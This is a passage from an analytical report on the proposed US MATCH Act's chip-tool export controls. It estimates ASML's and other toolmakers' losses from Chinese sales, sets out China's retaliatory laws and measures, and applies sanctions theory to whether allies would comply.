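| 33% | China's share of machine sales, 2025 | About €8.1 billion |
| 29% | China's share of all sales, 2025 | About €9.5 billion |
| 20% | China's expected share of all sales, 2026 | About €8.9 billion |
| $1 billion to $1.5 billion | Servicing revenue only | As stated |
| Up to $9 billion | Total Chinese sales at risk | As stated |
| About 5% | Loss of revenue if China could buy no DUV machines | About €1.6 billion on 2025 sales |

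The two dollar figures come from IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The servicing range fits the estimate of €1.3 billion for 2024. IO+ doesn't explain how it reached $9 billion, but the closest match is the €8.1 billion of machines China bought in 2025, converted at roughly $1.13 to the euro. The $9 billion is a ceiling, because ASML would lose that much only if it lost every sale to China and found no other buyer.

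The 5% estimate in *ASML shares fall after proposed U.S. export curbs* is probably too low. It assumes that older lithography tools make up 10 to 15% of ASML's sales and that China buys half of them. But EUV provided 48% of ASML's machine sales in 2025, and non-EUV machines brought in the other €12.7 billion, or 39% of total sales. China cannot buy EUV, so its €8.1 billion in purchases made up nearly two-thirds of non-EUV machine sales. The estimate must therefore leave out much of the DUV business.

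### From lost sales to net loss

An estimate should separate the sales the law would block from the revenue ASML would lose. The calculation below uses ASML's 2026 forecast and assumes that the Netherlands either adopts the controls or becomes subject to them for a full year. The first line follows from that forecast, and the rest depend on assumptions that readers can change.

| Step | Assumption | Amount |
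|---|---|---|
| Expected sales in China | 20% of €44.5 billion | €8.9 billion |
| Servicing and upgrades | Slightly above the 2024 estimate | €1.4 billion |
| Machines | The rest | €7.5 billion |
| Blocked machine sales | 80% | €6.0 billion |
| Blocked servicing | Half | €0.7 billion |
| Gross loss | | €6.7 billion (15% of total sales) |
| Machines sold elsewhere instead | 60% of those blocked | €3.6 billion |
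| Net loss | | €3.1 billion (7% of total sales) |

The 80% allows for sales the bill would still permit, such as dry DUV machines for unlisted fabs and equipment for foreign-owned plants. At 75%, the gross loss falls to 14%. A forecast that ASML would lose 14 to 15% of its revenue therefore makes sense if it assumes a partial ban and no replacement sales.

The loss depends most on how many of the blocked machines ASML could sell to someone else. If it found no other buyers, it would lose the full 15%. If it resold 90% of the machines, the net loss would be about 3%. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, gave investors a reason to expect a high resale rate. He argued that if China could not expand its chipmaking, production would move to other regions, because worldwide demand for chips would be unchanged (*ASML gains after Q2 beat, raises 2026 outlook on AI chip demand*).

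The shortage supports his argument for the next few years. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in the October interview that customers expect demand to exceed their own supply until at least 2028. ASML plans to raise its capacity for immersion machines by 30% in 2027 and is considering another 30% in 2028, but Fouquet said even that would not be enough. If the bill became law around the new year, the controls in the later House drafts would take effect in the second half of 2027, when ASML would still have other buyers waiting.

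But those buyers may not want the same machines. ASML attributed the growth of its Chinese business in 2026 mainly to mainstream logic chips, the ordinary processors and controllers in cars and appliances. In its 2025 report, it described mainstream business outside China as weak. Memory makers in South Korea and the United States need more immersion machines, but a European or American maker of car chips won't necessarily build a new fab because a Chinese one can't. Servicing revenue would be even harder to replace because it depends on machines already in China, although ASML could send some of the engineers to upgrade machines elsewhere.

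Expansion also creates a risk. Two increases of 30% would raise ASML's output from about 130 immersion machines a year to about 220. If the shortage ended just as the Chinese market closed, the company would have built factory space for customers it was no longer allowed to supply.

### Would ASML lose China anyway?

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP and a co-sponsor of the bill, told a Dutch newspaper that ASML's machines were bound to help China develop its own toolmakers, which would eventually "push ASML and others out of the market", IO+ reports. If he is right, the bill would cost ASML only the sales it could have made before Chinese competitors caught up, but it could cost the company decades of sales if he is wrong.

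ASML's Fouquet said in October that Chinese lithography companies posed no competitive threat because they had not made significant progress and lacked motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). That same month, ASML's Dassen warned that export limits would make Chinese rivals develop their own tools faster. Both statements can be true if Chinese fabs now have little reason to buy a worse machine and a ban would give them a reason.

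Chinese machines are still some way behind ASML's. Takshashila's *ASML’s Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026) describes early immersion machines from SMEE, a Shanghai toolmaker, and a tool from the Huawei-linked company SiCarrier that SMIC is testing. It compares these prototypes to where ASML was in the early 2010s. If that comparison is right, ASML could expect to keep most of its Chinese lithography customers into the 2030s if governments let it.

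### The other toolmakers

Tokyo Electron depends more on China than ASML does, with up to 44% of its 2024 revenue from there. It would lose sales of etching and deposition tools to the listed plants. A lithography ban would hurt it too, because it makes nearly all the world's coater/developers, and a fab that can't buy an immersion machine doesn't need the coater/developer that goes with it.

The immersion ban would affect Nikon directly. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* names Nikon's NSR-S631E among the machines the bill would cover. Canon makes no immersion machines, so it would lose sales only at the listed plants. Neither company has a long queue of EUV orders, as ASML does, to make up for lost business in China.

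The American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA earned a combined $19 billion in China in 2025, even though direct shipments from the United States to China fell by 34%, according to Tom's Hardware. One likely reason is that they supplied more Chinese customers from factories in other countries. Some of the revenue also comes from servicing, which is not counted as a shipment of machines. Customs data on American exports therefore understate how much these companies have at stake.

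### Suppliers

ASML buys from about 5,100 suppliers, and how much each would lose depends on which machines use its parts. Zeiss is the most exposed large supplier. It is the only supplier of optics for ASML's DUV and EUV lithography machines, according to longform.social, a blog that analysed ASML's annual report. ASML bought €4.4 billion of goods and services from Zeiss in 2025, up from €3.9 billion a year earlier. If a 7% fall in ASML's sales reduced those purchases in proportion, Zeiss would lose about €300 million a year in sales. The loss would probably be smaller while ASML can't build machines fast enough to meet demand, because Zeiss could supply optics for machines sold elsewhere.

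Trumpf has less to lose directly from a ban on immersion machines, because its lasers go into EUV machines, which China has never received. Cymer and Gigaphoton, which make the lasers in immersion machines, have more at stake, because they sell replacements for as long as a machine runs. They would lose part of that business if governments banned servicing as well as new sales.

### Contracts and servicing

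A ban would leave ASML with obligations to customers who had already ordered or installed its machines. According to IO+, more than 300 DUV machines are running in Chinese fabs. Counting older lithography models and measuring tools, ASML has about 1,400 machines installed in China. If the 2024 estimate of €1.3 billion a year is right, each machine brings in an average of just under €1 million a year, including upgrades.

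ASML's obligations to each customer depend on contracts that it does not publish. It has a stronger duty to service a machine under warranty or a prepaid service agreement than an old one whose owner pays for each repair. Sales contracts for controlled equipment usually make delivery depend on an export licence, so if the Dutch government refused one, ASML would normally not have to deliver. It might still have to return advance payments.

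ASML would lose the same revenue whether the American or the Dutch government imposed a ban, but a Dutch ban would give it a better defence in a Dutch court. If the Dutch government did not support an American ban, a Chinese buyer could cite the *Sensor* judgment of 1982 there, and ASML could not be sure of winning. ASML would also have to consider China's new penalties for companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

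ASML would also depend on American staff and parts. American citizens may work on its Chinese business under an exception to the "US persons" rule, but BIS could narrow that exception, and Cymer, as an American company, does not benefit from it. ASML might therefore have no replacement laser from Cymer that it could legally send, even if it had a Dutch licence, a willing Dutch engineer and a valid contract.

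### What ASML has to tell investors

ASML files annual reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, so investors can sue it in an American court if it misleads them. In its July results, the company warned that export controls could restrict shipments of machines, "including ordered systems", and limit its ability to obtain licences and service certain customers, but it did not estimate the cost.

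American securities law protects companies that make honest forecasts and attach meaningful warnings to them. ASML's warnings are therefore partly a legal precaution and don't show that it expects a ban. But the same rules make it risky for the company to overstate or understate the harm. If its executives called the bill ruinous in The Hague and harmless on a call with investors, they would have to explain the difference. Dassen's prediction that production would move elsewhere already makes it harder to argue that ASML would suffer badly in the short term.

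Investors' first reaction was mild. ASML's shares fell about 2.6% on news of the bill in April. That could mean investors expected a small loss, or that they thought a large one was possible but unlikely.

### Foreign-owned fabs in China

Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC have fabs in China that need foreign tools, and they need American permission to import many of them. They used to have "validated end-user" status, a standing permission that let suppliers ship approved equipment to named plants without separate licences. In August 2025 BIS announced it would end that status for the two Korean companies, and it soon withdrew TSMC's too. Both changes took effect on December 31, 2025, and BIS gave the companies annual permissions for 2026 instead. It had said it would license what the existing fabs needed to keep operating, but not to expand capacity or upgrade technology.

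This left the companies making plans that span decades with permissions that last only a year. A memory fab that cannot upgrade falls behind its competitors, even if it receives every spare part it needs. The change also gave Washington more influence over Seoul and Taipei, because BIS can decide each year whether to renew the permissions.

The MATCH Act's exemption for existing foreign-owned fabs would protect these companies from the bill's own restrictions, but it would not restore the standing permission that BIS withdrew. A fab would lose the exemption if its foreign owner sold it to a Chinese company. Since Chinese chipmakers are the most obvious buyers, an owner that wanted to leave China might have to accept a much lower price.

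The exemption also benefits toolmakers. ASML records machine sales by shipping destination, so a scanner for a Korean company's fab in China counts as a Chinese sale. Any estimate that treats all of ASML's Chinese revenue as lost therefore includes sales to some customers that the bill would exempt.

### Why American toolmakers want equal rules

The bill's Senate sponsors presented it as a way to "level the global playing field" for American technology, in the title of a press release that Stanciuc cites. An American toolmaker would do best if it could keep selling to China, less well under a joint ban, and worst under a ban that applied only to American companies.

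Suppose an American company sells $1 billion of etchers a year to a Chinese memory maker. If only the American government bans the sales, a Japanese competitor such as Tokyo Electron may get $700 million of them and spend part of the profit on developing better etchers for customers in Taiwan and South Korea. Under a joint ban, the American company still loses the $1 billion, but its competitor doesn't gain revenue that would help it compete in other markets.

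Among the American companies, Lam Research and Applied Materials have the most to gain if export rules also bind Tokyo Electron, because they compete directly with it in etching and deposition. KLA has less to gain because it dominates inspection and measurement, where a Chinese fab would find fewer foreign replacements.

American toolmakers might even lose sales from a ban on selling ASML's machines to China. A fab needs lithography, etching and deposition tools together, and one that uses multiple patterning needs more etching and deposition for each layer. If China can't get immersion machines for a new production line, it won't buy American etchers for that line either. If the production moved to another country, orders from there would replace some of the lost ones, but perhaps years later.

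The changes to the bill fit these interests better than they fit a wish for tight controls. The April revision dropped a country-wide ban on cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep holes in memory chips at very low temperatures, but kept the ban on immersion machines, which no American company makes. Tom's Hardware notes that Lam Research and Tokyo Electron dominate the market for cryogenic etching tools. American rules already restricted these tools for advanced fabs, so the change mostly preserved sales to ordinary ones. Toolmakers that earn 30% or more of their revenue in China had good reason to ask for the change, though the drafts don't show whether they did.

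### Could a toolmaker remove the American parts?

A foreign toolmaker might try to escape American jurisdiction by building machines without American technology. To succeed, it would have to make three changes, the last of which is the hardest.

1. **Replace American components.** For some parts, a foreign supplier already exists. ASML could buy more lasers for immersion machines from Gigaphoton and fewer from Cymer. It has no such alternative for the EUV light source, part of which it makes in San Diego.
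2. **Replace American software and designs.** Tom's Hardware notes that almost every advanced tool relies on American intellectual property somewhere, for example in chip-design software, measuring subsystems or the programs that control the process. A manufacturer can't remove this by changing supplier for a few parts. It has to redesign the systems and persuade chipmakers that the new versions are equally reliable.
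3. **Replace every chip made with American equipment.** Otherwise the FDPR could still cover the machine.

To get such chips, ASML would have to find or help build a fab with no American equipment. China is trying hardest to build such fabs, but McGuire estimates that a fab with only Chinese tools would probably be limited to 90-nanometre chips. Those might be good enough to run a pump or a valve, but probably not to serve as the fast processors that keep a wafer aligned to within a few nanometres.

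SMEE's new immersion machines, reportedly designed to avoid all American-origin intellectual property, are the closest thing to a test, but they are not yet ready for production. Unlike ASML, SMEE can rely on state support and on customers with no better choice. ASML would have to redesign machines that already work while its customers were asking for more of the existing ones. Its EUV machines took 13 years to go from a working prototype to a commercial product, according to Takshashila, although replacing parts in an established design should take less time.

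Building a separate model for China without American technology would be easier than redesigning everything, but hard to justify commercially. ASML would have to spend heavily on a machine that the Dutch government could still refuse to license. Washington could also respond by restricting parts for ASML's other machines, which would threaten the company's much larger sales outside China.

Replacing only some American parts would not take a machine outside the FDPR, but it could still be worthwhile because it would make the toolmaker less dependent on American deliveries. If BIS refused to license a spare laser or valve, ASML could use a Japanese or German one, if the Dutch government allowed the sale and ASML was willing to defy the American rule. American component makers would then lose orders for machines going to every country, not just China.

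## How can China punish allies that comply?

China can punish a toolmaker directly, by targeting the company's property, staff and customers in China, or indirectly, by withholding goods that other industries in the company's home country need. China has passed several laws for direct punishment, but withholding goods has done more damage so far. In October 2025, a Chinese export ban on one company's chips halted a car plant after 24 days.

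### The laws of 2021

China's commerce ministry issued a blocking law on January 9, 2021, called "Measures to Block the Improper Extraterritorial Application of Foreign Laws and Measures" (translation by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs). It covers foreign rules that stop Chinese companies from trading normally with third countries. An American ban on a Dutch company's sale to a Shanghai fab seems to fit, with the Netherlands as the third country. The ministry can target almost any foreign measure by issuing an order, whereas the European blocking statute applies only to the laws listed in its annex.

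The ministry issued no such order for five years. The first, on May 2, 2026, concerned American sanctions on five Chinese companies accused of trading in Iranian oil. According to Reed Smith, another law firm, the order forbids Chinese citizens and organisations to recognise, enforce or comply with those sanctions. A similar order on chip tools would probably bind ASML's and Tokyo Electron's subsidiaries in China, but not their head offices.

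The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which China adopted in June 2021, lets the government freeze foreign companies' assets in China, refuse visas to their staff and ban Chinese companies from dealing with them. In December 2025 the government sanctioned American companies that sell arms to Taiwan. WilmerHale's *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire* predicted little practical effect, because defence companies do little business in China. The same penalties would do much more harm to a toolmaker with billions of euros in Chinese sales.

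In August 2026 China barred six American organisations from dealing with anyone in the country because they had helped enforce American sanctions over Xinjiang (China Daily, *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs*, 2026). This is the closest precedent for punishing a toolmaker that follows American export rules, though a Dutch or Japanese company would be a different kind of target from an American organisation.

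### The decrees of 2026

In April 2026 China's State Council, its cabinet, published Decree 835, a set of regulations against "unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction". CMS's *State Council Decree 835*, a law firm's briefing, and Zheng, Ying and colleagues, of the Chinese firm Han Kun, explain how it works:

1. The justice ministry decides whether a foreign measure is unlawful. It considers international law, the harm to China, and whether the foreign state has a sufficient connection with the conduct it is regulating.
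2. Once the ministry announces its decision, nobody may carry out the measure or help to do so.
3. Officials can order a company that does so to stop. If it then breaches a formal prohibition order, they can fine it and restrict its trade, data transfers and travel.
4. The government can put foreign companies that "promote or participate in" the measure on a Malicious Entity List. It can then seize their assets, expel their staff, ban their products and extend the penalties to companies they control.
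5. Chinese customers can sue for compensation in Chinese courts.

Suppose BIS forbade ASML from servicing a Chinese fab and the Dutch government did not. If the Chinese justice ministry had declared the American rule unlawful, the fab could sue ASML for refusing to send an engineer. ASML's Chinese subsidiary could ask the ministry for permission to comply with the American rule, but CMS knew of no published case of a company getting such permission.

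China has so far used Decree 835 for other purposes. The justice ministry's first two decisions, on May 15 and August 19, 2026, concerned EU subsidy investigations involving Nuctech, which makes security scanners, and the online retailer JD.com. The ministry objected to European officials demanding information from inside China, but did not try to stop the JD.com investigation as a whole. As of August, CMS had found no public use of the Malicious Entity List or prohibition orders.

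Decree 835 fits cases where Washington regulates an ally's companies directly. It fits less well when the ally adopts the controls itself, because a Dutch law on exports from the Netherlands is not extraterritorial. China has Decree 834, on supply chains, for that situation. It lets officials investigate foreign companies that cut off normal trade with Chinese ones or restrict it selectively. Even a threat of damage to China's supply chains could be enough, according to a briefing by the law firm Linklaters on Conventus Law.

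Toolmakers and their governments therefore face different risks under the MATCH Act. A toolmaker has a better defence in China if its own government bans the sale, because it can say it is obeying the law of the country it exports from. But Beijing can then blame the whole country for its government's choice. If the Dutch government instead leaves the ban to Washington, it can tell Beijing that it objected, while its toolmaker faces the legal risk.

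On November 30, 2026, three American government bodies warned that companies could be punished under China's Decree 835 for complying with export controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Warn China Decrees Raise Legal Risks for American Firms* (2026). China's commerce ministry replied that the decrees did not target any particular country. Four days after the warning, *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, cited the April regulations in attacking the MATCH Act but did not threaten ASML with any specific penalty.

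China has a good reason not to use its harshest penalties on ASML. Chinese fabs have no comparable supplier of immersion machines, so a ban on dealing with ASML would cut them off from its parts and engineers, which is what American officials want. A toolmaker whose products Chinese companies can nearly match, such as a maker of etchers, has less protection from such penalties.

### The rare-earth rule

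Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which go into the strong magnets in electric motors and missiles. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply. On October 9, 2025, its commerce ministry announced controls that applied outside China and resembled the two main American rules. One test, like the de minimis rule, covered specified foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. Another, like the FDPR, covered goods made abroad with certain Chinese rare-earth technology.

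The 0.1% threshold was so low that a covered component worth $100,000 would have needed a Chinese licence if it contained $100 of Chinese rare earths. Under the usual American threshold of 25%, the same component could contain up to $25,000 of controlled American parts without needing an American licence. The ministry also planned to review case by case any application connected with making advanced chips or the tools for them. ASML's machines use magnets to move wafers, so China could have delayed parts for machines going to Taiwan or the United States as well.

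The main provisions on foreign-made goods were due to start on December 1, 2025, but China suspended the rule on November 7 as part of a truce with Washington. In return, the United States agreed to roll back an expansion of its own curbs on Chinese companies, according to Fortune (2025). FDD (2025), an American think tank, believes Beijing delayed the rule instead of cancelling it to keep its options open.

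The one-year suspension was due to end on November 10, 2026. On November 9, China extended it to January 10, 2027, during talks on a lasting trade deal, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The American suspension of the Affiliates Rule ends on the same day. If the president signs the MATCH Act in December 2026, China will have to decide within weeks whether to let the rare-earth rule take effect.

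The suspension left older controls in place. Since April 2025, exporters have needed a licence for each shipment of seven other rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). These include dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets work at high temperatures. A Chinese licensing officer could slow deliveries to one ally without a public announcement, much as Dutch officials stopped an EUV shipment in 2019 by not renewing a licence.

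### Nexperia

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes cheap transistors and diodes. Carmakers use hundreds of them in each vehicle. Its owner is Wingtech, a Chinese company that the United States put on the Entity List in December 2024. At the end of September 2025, the Affiliates Rule extended the list's export restrictions to Nexperia.

On September 30 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to take the power to block Nexperia's decisions. He cited serious management failings and a risk that the company's technology would leave Europe. The next day an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng. Court papers later showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Zhang would almost certainly have to leave if Nexperia wanted an exemption from American restrictions.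 Karremans denied acting on American orders.

China's commerce ministry retaliated on October 4 by banning Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain products. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe but sent about 70% of the resulting chips to China for packaging and testing, so the ban cut European customers off from chips made in Europe. By mid-October, the European carmakers' association was warning that assembly lines could soon stop.

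Honda halted its plant in Celaya, Mexico, on October 28. The parts maker Bosch cut working hours at factories in Germany and Portugal. The ban came close to stopping European car production, but car plants mostly kept running on stocks and substitutes. Other companies make similar chips, but carmakers could not switch suppliers quickly because they test and approve each part before using it.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea on October 30. Two days later China said it would exempt some Nexperia exports, and shipments for civilian use began to resume the following week. Karremans suspended his order on November 19. The company stayed divided. Its Dutch head office had stopped sending wafers to the Chinese unit, and in February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended.

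China needed only an ordinary export ban, not its blocking law or its sanctions law, and most of the cost fell on carmakers that had no part in the dispute. Relief came after a meeting between Washington and Beijing, so the Dutch did not win it alone. The Nexperia case is weaker evidence about chip-tool controls, because Beijing was responding to the seizure of control over a Chinese-owned company, a more direct provocation than an export licence.

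### Japan in 2026

China's measures against Japan followed Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks on Taiwan in November 2025. The commerce ministry imposed controls on a first group of Japanese organisations in February 2026, and on June 29 it added the 40 that Hsiao reported. They fall into two groups of 20:

- **The export-control list.** Exporters may not sell these organisations any Chinese dual-use goods. The ban also forbids people outside China to pass on goods of Chinese origin, so it is itself an extraterritorial control. The list includes the National Institute for Defense Studies.
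- **The watch list.** Exporters to these organisations face stricter checks. The ministry said it could not verify who would use the goods or for what purpose. The list includes the engineering company Mitsui E&S.

The ministry cited national security and non-proliferation as its legal grounds, and a spokesperson said the aim was to curb Japan's "neo-militarism", according to Xinhua's *China adds 20 Japanese entities to export control list* (2026). China Economic Review's *China adds 20 Japanese entities to export control list* (2026) reports that the ministry also accused Japan of trying to acquire nuclear weapons. The ministry did not mention chip tools in either explanation.

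China gave a commercial reason for restricting dichlorosilane, a gas that fabs use to deposit thin films. It said Japanese companies were dumping the gas (selling it at unfairly low prices) and harming Chinese producers. Since September 8, 2026, importers have had to pay customs a deposit of up to 99.2% while China investigates. ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026) names Shin-Etsu Chemical among the companies affected.

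The deposit reduces Japanese sales to China but does not cut off any supplies to Japan. It also raises costs for Chinese fabs, because Japan is the leading producer of the purest grade. The dumping complaint may be genuine, but China opened the investigation in January, during the quarrel over Taiwan.

### Has China retaliated for chip-tool controls?

The table compares China's main trade measures with what happened just before them. Timing can suggest a motive but can't prove one.

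| Chinese measure | What came before | Who was affected | Reason China gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium, July 3, 2023 | Dutch chip-tool rule, three days earlier | Buyers in every country | National security |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, December 3, 2024 | American chip-tool rule, one day earlier | United States | National security |
| Nexperia export ban, October 4, 2025 | Dutch intervention, four days earlier | Carmakers in several countries | Dutch interference in a company |
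| Rare-earth rule, October 9, 2025 | Affiliates Rule, announced ten days earlier | Buyers in every country | National security |
| Japanese listings, February and June 2026 | Takaichi's remarks on Taiwan | Japanese organisations | Japanese militarism |
| Dichlorosilane deposits, September 2026 | The same quarrel | Japanese chemical companies | Dumping |

China has clearly answered American chip-tool controls with restrictions on minerals. Its 2024 minerals ban came too soon after the American rule to be a coincidence. The ban applied only to the United States, although the Netherlands and Japan had also restricted tools. China later suspended it, and in November 2026 extended the suspension to January 27, 2027, according to *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

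The evidence that China has punished allies for chip-tool controls is much weaker. China's 2023 licensing rule came three days after the Dutch published their controls, but it applied to every country, and Washington was also preparing tighter controls at the time. The measures that singled out the Netherlands or Japan followed disputes over Nexperia and Taiwan. Beijing may have accepted the allies' earlier controls because they were narrow and did not name China. If so, its past response is weak evidence of how it would respond to the broader bans the MATCH Act calls for.

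China has also used threats that it didn't have to carry out. In September 2024, according to press reports, Chinese officials warned Japan of severe economic retaliation if it further restricted the sale and servicing of chip tools. Toyota reportedly feared that China would cut off minerals that carmakers need. If Japan held back because of the warning, the table would not include it, so counting only actual retaliation would understate China's influence.

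### Why no ally wants to go first

China can concentrate its retaliation on a government that acts alone. Suppose China is willing to spend enough on retaliation to cause €3 billion of damage in total. If the Netherlands alone bans servicing, Dutch companies could bear all of it. If the Netherlands, Japan and Germany act on the same day and China spreads the damage equally, each country loses €1 billion. So each has a reason to wait for the others, even if all three want the ban.

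Acting together protects allies less against a measure like the rare-earth rule, which could hit every country at once. But such a measure would also do China more harm, by reducing its export sales and giving all its customers a reason to look for other suppliers. Stockpiles and new mines would make allies less dependent on China, though they take years to build.

Beijing also has something to offer allies that resist American export rules. On November 25, 2026, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that his government was working to stop the MATCH Act from passing. *US bid to extend China tech curbs 'comes at allies' expense'* (Chen 2026, Global Times) reports that he and his Chinese counterpart issued a joint declaration reaffirming their consultations on export controls and semiconductors. A Dutch ban on servicing would put those talks at risk, and the Netherlands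 could not count on Washington to protect it, since American negotiators suspended the Affiliates Rule in the 2025 truce while the Dutch were still dealing with Nexperia.

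## Do threats bring allies into line or drive them away?

American threats have both brought allies into line and driven them away. In spring 1982, European governments made small concessions while Reagan was only threatening to extend his pipeline embargo to their firms. After he extended it, they told those firms to ignore him. In 2023 and 2024, under quieter pressure, the Netherlands and Japan tightened their own export controls on chipmaking tools but kept control of licensing decisions. As of December 9, 2026, neither country had publicly offered new controls in response to the MATCH Act.

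Two think tanks make opposite predictions about the bill. CNAS welcomes its deadline as "a clear stick" and considers the diplomatic harm "real but justified". It argues that relations with allies have survived major shocks, so one more firm step is unlikely to break them. CSIS thinks the same shocks, including steep American tariffs and repeated threats to invade a NATO member, have left allies less willing to cooperate.

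### What political scientists expect

Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, studied 99 cases of economic sanctions since 1945. One country usually takes the lead, and the others are tempted to let it bear the cost while they go on trading. To bring them in, the leader threatens them or offers them rewards on some other issue. This works only if the others believe the leader will follow through. The leader can convince them by accepting heavy costs itself or by acting through an international institution, because backing out would then be embarrassing. In Martin's data, costlier sanctions went with more cooperation. But she warns that the data may leave out cases in which every country waited for another to lead and none imposed sanctions.

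*The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) predicts that threats against allies will be rare but effective. A government that expects many future disputes with its opponent fears that giving in now will weaken it later. An ally expects fewer disputes, so it gives more weight to the immediate harm from sanctions. In 1991 the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel over new settlements in the occupied territories, and the next year a new Israeli government agreed to a freeze. By contrast, far harsher UN sanctions did not get Iraq to leave Kuwait.

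Drezner adds that threatening an ally makes sense only if the penalty would hurt the ally much more than the country imposing it. ASML is a poor target by that test because cutting it off would also stop deliveries of machines to TSMC and Intel. His theory also implies that threats can become less effective when repeated, because a Dutch minister who expects a new American demand every year has more reason to resist the current one.

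Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponised interdependence* that a country can cut others off from a network if it has legal authority over a hub that everyone needs, and institutions able to use that authority. They developed the theory from financial messaging and the internet, but the foreign direct product rule fits it well, with BIS as the institution. They warn that overuse could lead allies to reconsider their dependence. European allies are the most likely to do real damage, because they control other hubs or could build alternatives.

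### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Suppose an ally gains 10 from selling a tool to China but loses 4 in security, for a net gain of 6. Washington threatens a penalty of 15, and the ally thinks the chance of suffering it is p. Defying Washington is then worth 6 − 15p. If complying is worth 0, the ally complies when p is above 0.4.

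Complying can have costs of its own. The table adds them one at a time.

| Added cost of complying | Total value of complying | Ally complies if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.40 |
| Lost sovereignty, 3 | −3 | 0.60 |
| Chinese retaliation, 3 | −6 | 0.80 |
| A rival makes the sales instead, so the security harm of 4 remains | −10 | 1.07 |

In the last row, which assumes complete backfilling, the threat would work only if the probability of the penalty were above 1, which is impossible. It therefore fails even if the penalty is certain. If the rival could replace less than three-quarters of the sales, a penalty that was certain to follow would still work.

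An ally that sees no danger in the tool is just as hard to sway. Selling is then worth the full 10 to it, and the threshold is again 1.07 if complying reduces its sovereignty and brings retaliation. Persuading the Dutch that older immersion machines are dangerous could therefore help Washington as much as stopping a rival from backfilling.

Washington could offset backfilling by raising the penalty from 15 to 20, which lowers the threshold to 0.80. Persuading the rival to stop selling too would have the same effect. If three countries also split the Chinese retaliation equally, the threshold falls further, to 0.67, and if they negotiate terms that none of them regards as a loss of sovereignty, it falls to 0.47. A harsher penalty doesn't reduce the retaliation each country faces or its concerns about sovereignty, and it may be less credible. If Washington doubles the penalty but the ally thinks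 it half as likely, the expected penalty stays the same.

The example also shows why allies watch one another. Suppose two allies could each replace the other's sales, and both put p at 0.9. Each complies if it expects the other to comply, because the threshold is then 0.80, but keeps selling if it expects the other to sell. The same American threat could therefore produce a joint ban or no ban at all.

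The MATCH Act's main threat is that Washington will impose much the same ban the ally refused to adopt, rather than a separate penalty. Suppose the ally loses the same sales and sovereignty either way, but China retaliates only if the ally adopts the ban itself. Complying is then worth −6 to the ally and an American ban −3, so the ally does better by waiting, however likely enforcement is.

To change that choice, Washington would have to threaten something worse than the ban or offer something in return for complying. The later House drafts do a little of both. They suggest restricting the supply of American components to foreign toolmakers, and they would allow allies that write their own licensing rules to make them slightly softer than the American ones.

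### Comparing the four episodes

| Episode | What Washington threatened or did | What allies conceded | What else may explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 1982 | Threatened to extend the pipeline embargo | Modest import cuts and dearer credit for Moscow | An American offer to support the French franc |
| June to November 1982 | Extended the embargo and punished firms | Talks on trade with the Soviet bloc | Washington needed allied help with missiles |
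| 2023 | Made no public threat, but controlled its own tools first | National control lists | The allies' own security concerns |
| 2024 | Claimed control over older Dutch machines and prepared a wider FDPR | Dutch licensing of those machines, but no ban on servicing | The Dutch got the licensing decision back |
| 2026 | Prepared to pass the MATCH Act | Nothing announced by December 9 | The bill was not yet law |

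#### 1982

The allies made real but small concessions that spring. In March the European Community cut imports of about 60 Soviet products, worth some $150 million. By May the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had raised the interest rates on credit to Moscow. According to *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy* (Nephew 2019), a history by a former State Department sanctions official, American diplomats used the threat of a wider embargo to get the credit terms. They also promised to support the franc if France pushed for limits on Soviet credit, combining threat and reward as Martin describes.

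Reagan then refused to honour the promise about the franc, and President Mitterrand announced that France would take no further economic measures against Moscow. On June 18 Reagan extended the embargo. He had now broken the promise and carried out the threat, so the allies had little left to gain by cooperating.

Nephew writes that European firms began to comply with the threat, as the administration had expected, because they cared more about profits than about sovereignty. But their governments then ordered them to deliver. Each government that did so made it easier for the next, which Martin calls "negative bandwagoning". Joint action can therefore help allies resist as well as comply, because it is harder for Washington to punish four allies than one.

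Europeans also noticed that Washington was avoiding costs of its own, since Reagan had lifted an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union and would not restore it. Romanow and Inboden (2022), in *The Lessons of Reagan’s Pipeline Crisis for Competing with China*, blame the policy's failure on this unequal burden and on how badly the administration underestimated the allies' commitment to the pipeline. The policy was also hurting American companies, and members of Congress considered making such sanctions depend on allied approval.

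Reagan probably had reasons besides European defiance for giving way in November. Romanow and Inboden stress that the new secretary of state, George Shultz, thought the pipeline mattered less than getting allied support for placing American nuclear missiles in Europe the following year. The detailed accounts of 1982 also overlap, because Nephew takes much of his history from Martin's book, *Coercive cooperation*.

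#### 2023

The United States restricted exports of its own chipmaking tools in October 2022, three months before it reached an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan. In Martin's theory, accepting the loss of American sales should have made American diplomats more convincing. But the restrictions also let allied toolmakers take over Chinese customers, so allied governments had more to lose by joining.

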